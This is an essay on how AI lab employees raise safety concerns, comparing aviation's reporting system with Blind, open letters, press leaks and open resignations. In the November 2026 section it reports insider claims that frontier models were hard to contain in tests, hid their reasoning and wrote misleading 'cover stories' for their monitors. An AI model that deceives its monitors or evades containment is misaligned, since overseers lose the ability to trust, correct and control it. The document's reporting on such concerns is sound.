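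In November 2026, Boeing's safety chief told a conference that employees keep sharing information if they feel heard, respected and above all protected, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). The day before, Boeing's commercial division had announced it would cut 5% of its workforce. The panel had named furlough rankings as a possible means of retaliation, so some staff may well wait until the cuts are over to report anything.

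### How far AI labs resemble airlines

The ASRS depends on several things that AI labs lack, including shared standards. If a controller assigns one altitude and a pilot flies at another, everyone in aviation agrees that something went wrong. Labs largely write their own safety rules, so an employee reporting a concern often has no agreed standard to cite.

De-identification also works much better for airlines than for AI labs. Thousands of pilots pass the same marking at Los Angeles airport every month, so a report about it remains useful without the pilot's name, the airline or the date. There are only a handful of frontier labs. If NASA's analysts removed the names of the researcher and the lab from a report about a failed test, the lab's managers would still recognise the test and know which few people had seen it. Removing the test details too would protect the researcher better, but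 other labs would learn almost nothing from what remained.

The FAA can persuade pilots to report by promising not to suspend their licences. AI researchers have no licence and fear dismissal by their employer, so a regulator's waiver would offer them very little. An agreement like those used in the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) might help more, but few lab employees have a union to negotiate one or to sit on the committee that reviews reports.

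Aviation alerts also go to people whose regulator can ground aircraft. The European AI Office has somewhat similar powers over AI models, but no US agency does.

Perhaps the largest difference is in what people report. The ASRS waiver covers honest mistakes, whereas the researcher suspects that managers left out a test result on purpose. Such reports have been difficult in aviation too, as at Boeing, even though the industry has a strong regulator and a whistleblower law more than 20 years old.

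Some events at labs are much more like a runway mix-up. Suppose an engineer misconfigures a test environment and a model briefly gets access to the internet. Nobody meant any harm, and every other lab could learn from a description of the error. NASA lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American professions that have modelled their own reporting systems on NASA's, so the method can work outside aviation. But the engineer's colleagues would probably recognise the incident however carefully someone edited the report, and the engineer would want a written promise from the lab not to dismiss them for it.

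## What anonymous employee channels have achieved in technology and AI companies

NASA and the SEC count the reports they receive and publish some of the results. Nobody does this for technology companies, so the best way to judge their anonymous channels is to follow individual cases. A disclosure can get attention, lead a company to change its conduct, or be confirmed as true by the company, a court or someone else with access to the evidence. One of these outcomes can happen without the others. For example, millions of people may read a claim that nobody ever checks, or a company may give in to its staff without anyone having revealed a new fact.

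### What people discuss on Blind

Blind's founders worked at Naver, a South Korean search company whose staff aired complaints on an anonymous message board until managers shut it down around 2010. They built Blind as an independent replacement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The morale of tech workers is plunging as layoffs mount* (2026) reports that Blind now has more than 3.5 million registered users in North America, including current and former staff of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

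These users talk mostly about pay and careers. *Blind Leading the Blind* (Chaudhary, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) collected 767,000 posts written between October 2015 and February 2023, and about a quarter of them contained the phrase "total compensation". The ten busiest boards included work visas, housing and investments. The study left out the private boards that only one company's staff can read, where someone would be more likely to mention a problem with an unreleased model.

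Layoffs have since become a major topic on Blind. By the site's own count, Meta and Microsoft employees wrote about career success more than four times as often as job insecurity until the autumn of 2022, and since then have written about insecurity roughly 1.5 times as often as success. A current and a former Amazon employee said that managers sometimes responded on internal messaging channels to rumours from Blind. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that layoff rumours on the site often prove correct, but gives no figure. An engineer whom Oracle laid off in March found it hard to tell which posts were true, though reading them made the news less of a shock.

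Blind earns money by selling employers data about what their staff discuss, such as which keywords are trending, and has nearly 100 corporate clients. If employees at a lab started writing about a skipped safety test, their managers could learn of it from this data without learning who wrote the posts. That might prompt someone to investigate the test or try to identify the employees who posted.

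### Korean Air and Asiana

Blind's best-known success began on 5 December 2014, when Heather Cho, a Korean Air vice-president and the chairman's daughter, berated a flight attendant for serving her macadamia nuts in a bag instead of on a plate, and delayed the flight's departure from New York. Employees discussed the incident on Blind, where the mainstream press picked it up, according to HR Dive's summary of a Forbes Asia article. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *Former Korean Air executive’s ‘nut rage’ lands her in custody* that a court had ordered Cho's detention by the end of the month. She resigned from one of her executive posts, and DMARGE reports that a court found her guilty of obstructing aviation safety and she spent five months in prison.

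This case had all three results, but Blind deserves credit mainly for the attention. The finding depended on investigators and witnesses. Police said a company executive had ordered staff to delete records of the incident, and a first-class passenger supported the crew's account. The story might well have come out anyway, since 250 passengers were on the delayed plane, whereas a failed test inside an AI lab usually has no outside witnesses.

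A case at a rival airline, Asiana, had less effect. In February 2018, posts on Blind accused the chairman of its parent company of inappropriate physical contact with female flight attendants. He apologised, saying "it was all my carelessness and responsibility", but the company told Reuters that it had taken no action against him (The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korean chat app brings #MeToo movement to the country*). His apology is close to an admission but doesn't establish what he did.

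When Blind opened a board for stories of sexual harassment, more than 500 posts appeared there within a day. Distrust of official channels helps explain the demand. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, 61% of South Korean respondents at private companies said they would bypass their employer's hotline because they didn't trust it to keep complaints confidential, compared with 37% across the Asia-Pacific region. But many users told Reuters they had not yet seen much change at work. One said Blind had shown him how much his company needed to correct, but he hadn't seen "any sweeping change yet".

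There is no sign that Blind has revealed an AI safety concern in the same way. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 anonymous disclosures about AI between March 2025 and February 2026, and no entry mentions Blind. This is limited evidence, because AIWI selected the cases and may never have seen a post on a lab's private board.

### The Amazon letter

People who sign an open letter can vouch only for what they all know. If only four people saw a failed test, a thousand colleagues can't confirm it, so a letter with a thousand signatures is usually about something already public.

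In late November 2025, more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees, from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians, signed a letter to the company's leaders accusing Amazon of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They wanted a public plan to run every data centre on renewable energy, a say in how the company uses AI, and a pledge that its AI would not be used for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

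Amazon called the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in carbon-free energy, but conceded none of the demands in that response. The signers were right that Amazon's emissions had grown since 2019, but this information was already public, and it doesn't show whether the company will reach its target of net-zero emissions by 2040.

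The signers made up less than 0.1% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees. Many of the others had probably never seen the letter, and some may have been afraid to sign it, so the signature count gives only a minimum level of support. Estimating what share of the workforce agrees would require surveying a random sample.

### "We Will Not Be Divided" and the Pentagon

Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits on military AI. It had just over 200 signatures on its first Thursday (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*) and nearly 900 by 10 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). About half of the early signers were unnamed.

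Anonymity suited the letter's purpose. The signers argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A Google engineer who wanted to gauge support at OpenAI needed a trustworthy count much more than a list of names.

OpenAI's response was mixed. Sam Altman told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget. But OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. By the following Tuesday, OpenAI was renegotiating the deal, and Altman had written to staff that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

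The new wording barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Mills reported that the ban covered surveillance using personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency couldn't use its services without another contract change. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance terms a significant improvement but said they did not cover autonomous weapons, the signers' other main concern. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract, which would have shown whether other clauses weakened the new promises.

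OpenAI changed its conduct, at least on paper, but it's hard to say how much the letter contributed. Altman would have had good reasons to renegotiate the deal even without the letter. Customers were switching to Anthropic's Claude, which reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, and some researchers criticised the deal under their own names.

In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The withdrawal became public only in April, and it is unclear whether staff pressure influenced it. On 27 April, more than 600 employees sent a letter urging Google's chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Google signed a classified deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

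The staff drew plenty of attention but achieved almost nothing else. The contract states that Google's AI "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Bullock believes that phrase has no legal force. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that Google also gave up any right to veto lawful government decisions and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

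An earlier protest at Google achieved more. In 2018, thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. Staff may have less leverage now, because large technology companies have laid off more than 150,000 people since 2022 and it is harder to threaten to leave.

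### Pacing the Frontier

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, included many of the labs' own leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development, in case AI systems begin designing their successors faster than people can understand or control. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

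Staff could sign anonymously. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, contains 1,134 signers, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous. That is about half the anonymous share of "We Will Not Be Divided". Signing is presumably less frightening when your chief executive has signed too, but nearly a quarter still withheld their names, which suggests that some feared something besides their managers, such as online abuse or trouble with a future employer. Willison later reported a total of 1,324 signers.

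The number of signatures overstates how much the signers agreed. Seventy of them commented on the first day. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted "much more clarity" about what pacing meant. People with such different views could all sign because the statement asked only for the option to slow down.

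The comments contain many opinions and few new facts. In one of the more informative comments, Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early training of Anthropic's models, wrote that the models were doing more of the work each month, including designing and analysing experiments. Little of this was new, since Anthropic had argued in research published in June that Claude wrote most of the code added to its codebase.

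In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the idea and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta was less united. On the day its chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI's statement did not announce a change in how it developed models. Staff pressure is also an unlikely explanation for the statement, because OpenAI's own chief scientist had signed the letter.

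### Leaks to the press

Most of the 16 disclosures on AIWI's list reached the public through journalists. The table shows five of them and the effects AIWI attributes to each.

| What insiders disclosed | Sources | What followed | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children (August 2025) | One employee | Meta revised the rules, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies | Yes, Meta confirmed that the document was real |
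| OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days (April 2025) | Eight people who knew the testing process | Scrutiny from Congress | Partly, by the evaluator METR |
| Users asked xAI's Grok for child sexual abuse material, and it sometimes produced it (September 2025) | More than 30 current and former workers | Criminal investigations in France and Malaysia | No official finding listed |
| xAI's internal disorder contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts (July 2025) | xAI employees and a company letter to lawmakers | The US government cancelled a contract | Partly, xAI blamed outdated instructions |
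| OpenAI grew reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms (December 2025) | Four people | Wide press coverage | No confirmation listed |

In the Meta case, a single anonymous employee achieved all three results. The disclosure concerned a 200-page internal document that Meta's legal and engineering teams had approved. Reporters could ask Meta whether the document was real, and the company couldn't easily deny it. Meta could have dismissed a letter about child safety much more easily, even one with a thousand signatures. The document also covered an official policy that many people had probably read, so disclosing it may not have narrowed the list of suspects much.

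The report on OpenAI's testing is closest to our researcher's missing test result. The sources gave details that outsiders could not have known, including that some tests used earlier versions of a model rather than the one OpenAI released. METR, which had worked with OpenAI, supported the account. But AIWI lists only debate and political scrutiny as the report's effects, and doesn't say that OpenAI lengthened its tests.

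AIWI tends to give disclosures too much credit for later events. It presents a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of anonymous disclosures because the raid came days after a Washington Post story in February 2026. Police would probably have needed longer than that to prepare a raid, and AIWI's entry for the September disclosure mentions a French criminal investigation. AIWI also lists about 600 layoffs at Meta among the results of leaks about a disappointing model, although Meta would have known about the model's problems without the leaks.

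The list can't show that the press works better than other channels, either. AIWI seems to have built it from news coverage, so if an employee used a hotline and the lab quietly fixed the problem, the case would never appear. Some of the sources weren't lab employees. One was a former Pentagon contracting official, and in another case they included non-profit leaders who spoke under their own names.

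### The warnings of November 2026

The more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios in November went further than the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Mills, they said the most advanced internal models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public, and some insiders thought the companies should stop training them. Others believed the control problems could be fixed.

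These claims are about what happened inside the labs, so they are more useful than a statement that AI is moving too fast. They are still hard for readers to check, because the story doesn't identify the models or give any test results.

In response, OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and noted that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither response, as quoted, disputed that the debates were taking place. That makes the story more believable, but it doesn't confirm how any model behaved. Anthropic had delayed the training before the story appeared, so the story can't have caused the delay.

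### Speaking under their own names

Jacob Coxon got far more attention by resigning openly in September 2026 than any anonymous AI lab employee seems to have received. He was already one of hundreds of named signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. After his resignation posts reached more than 100 million people, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and readers could confirm who he was. He had also made a sacrifice to speak out, so he was harder to dismiss as a crank. He still had to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt", because sceptics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products seem powerful.

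Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune. He introduced one later that month, but Congress hasn't passed it. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before, so Coxon probably affected the bill's timing more than its content. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Coxon's central claim, that both companies cared more about winning the race than about safety, is a judgement that test logs couldn't prove or disprove.

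Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her resignation showed the public that a senior manager thought the company had rushed its decision, which Altman had also admitted in his memo, but it didn't reveal what the unpublished parts of the contract allowed.

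Some employees have criticised OpenAI openly and kept their jobs, at least for a while. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote in March that he didn't think the Pentagon deal "was worth it", in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views. Joshua Achiam had publicly objected the previous autumn to the subpoenas OpenAI sent to non-profits that criticised it. Both men appear as OpenAI employees on the July list of signers, as does Jasmine Wang. OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months later, but it gave a reason other than her signing, and more than 300 of her colleagues had also signed.

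McLaughlin and Achiam were objecting to decisions that the public already knew about, so they didn't need to disclose anything confidential.
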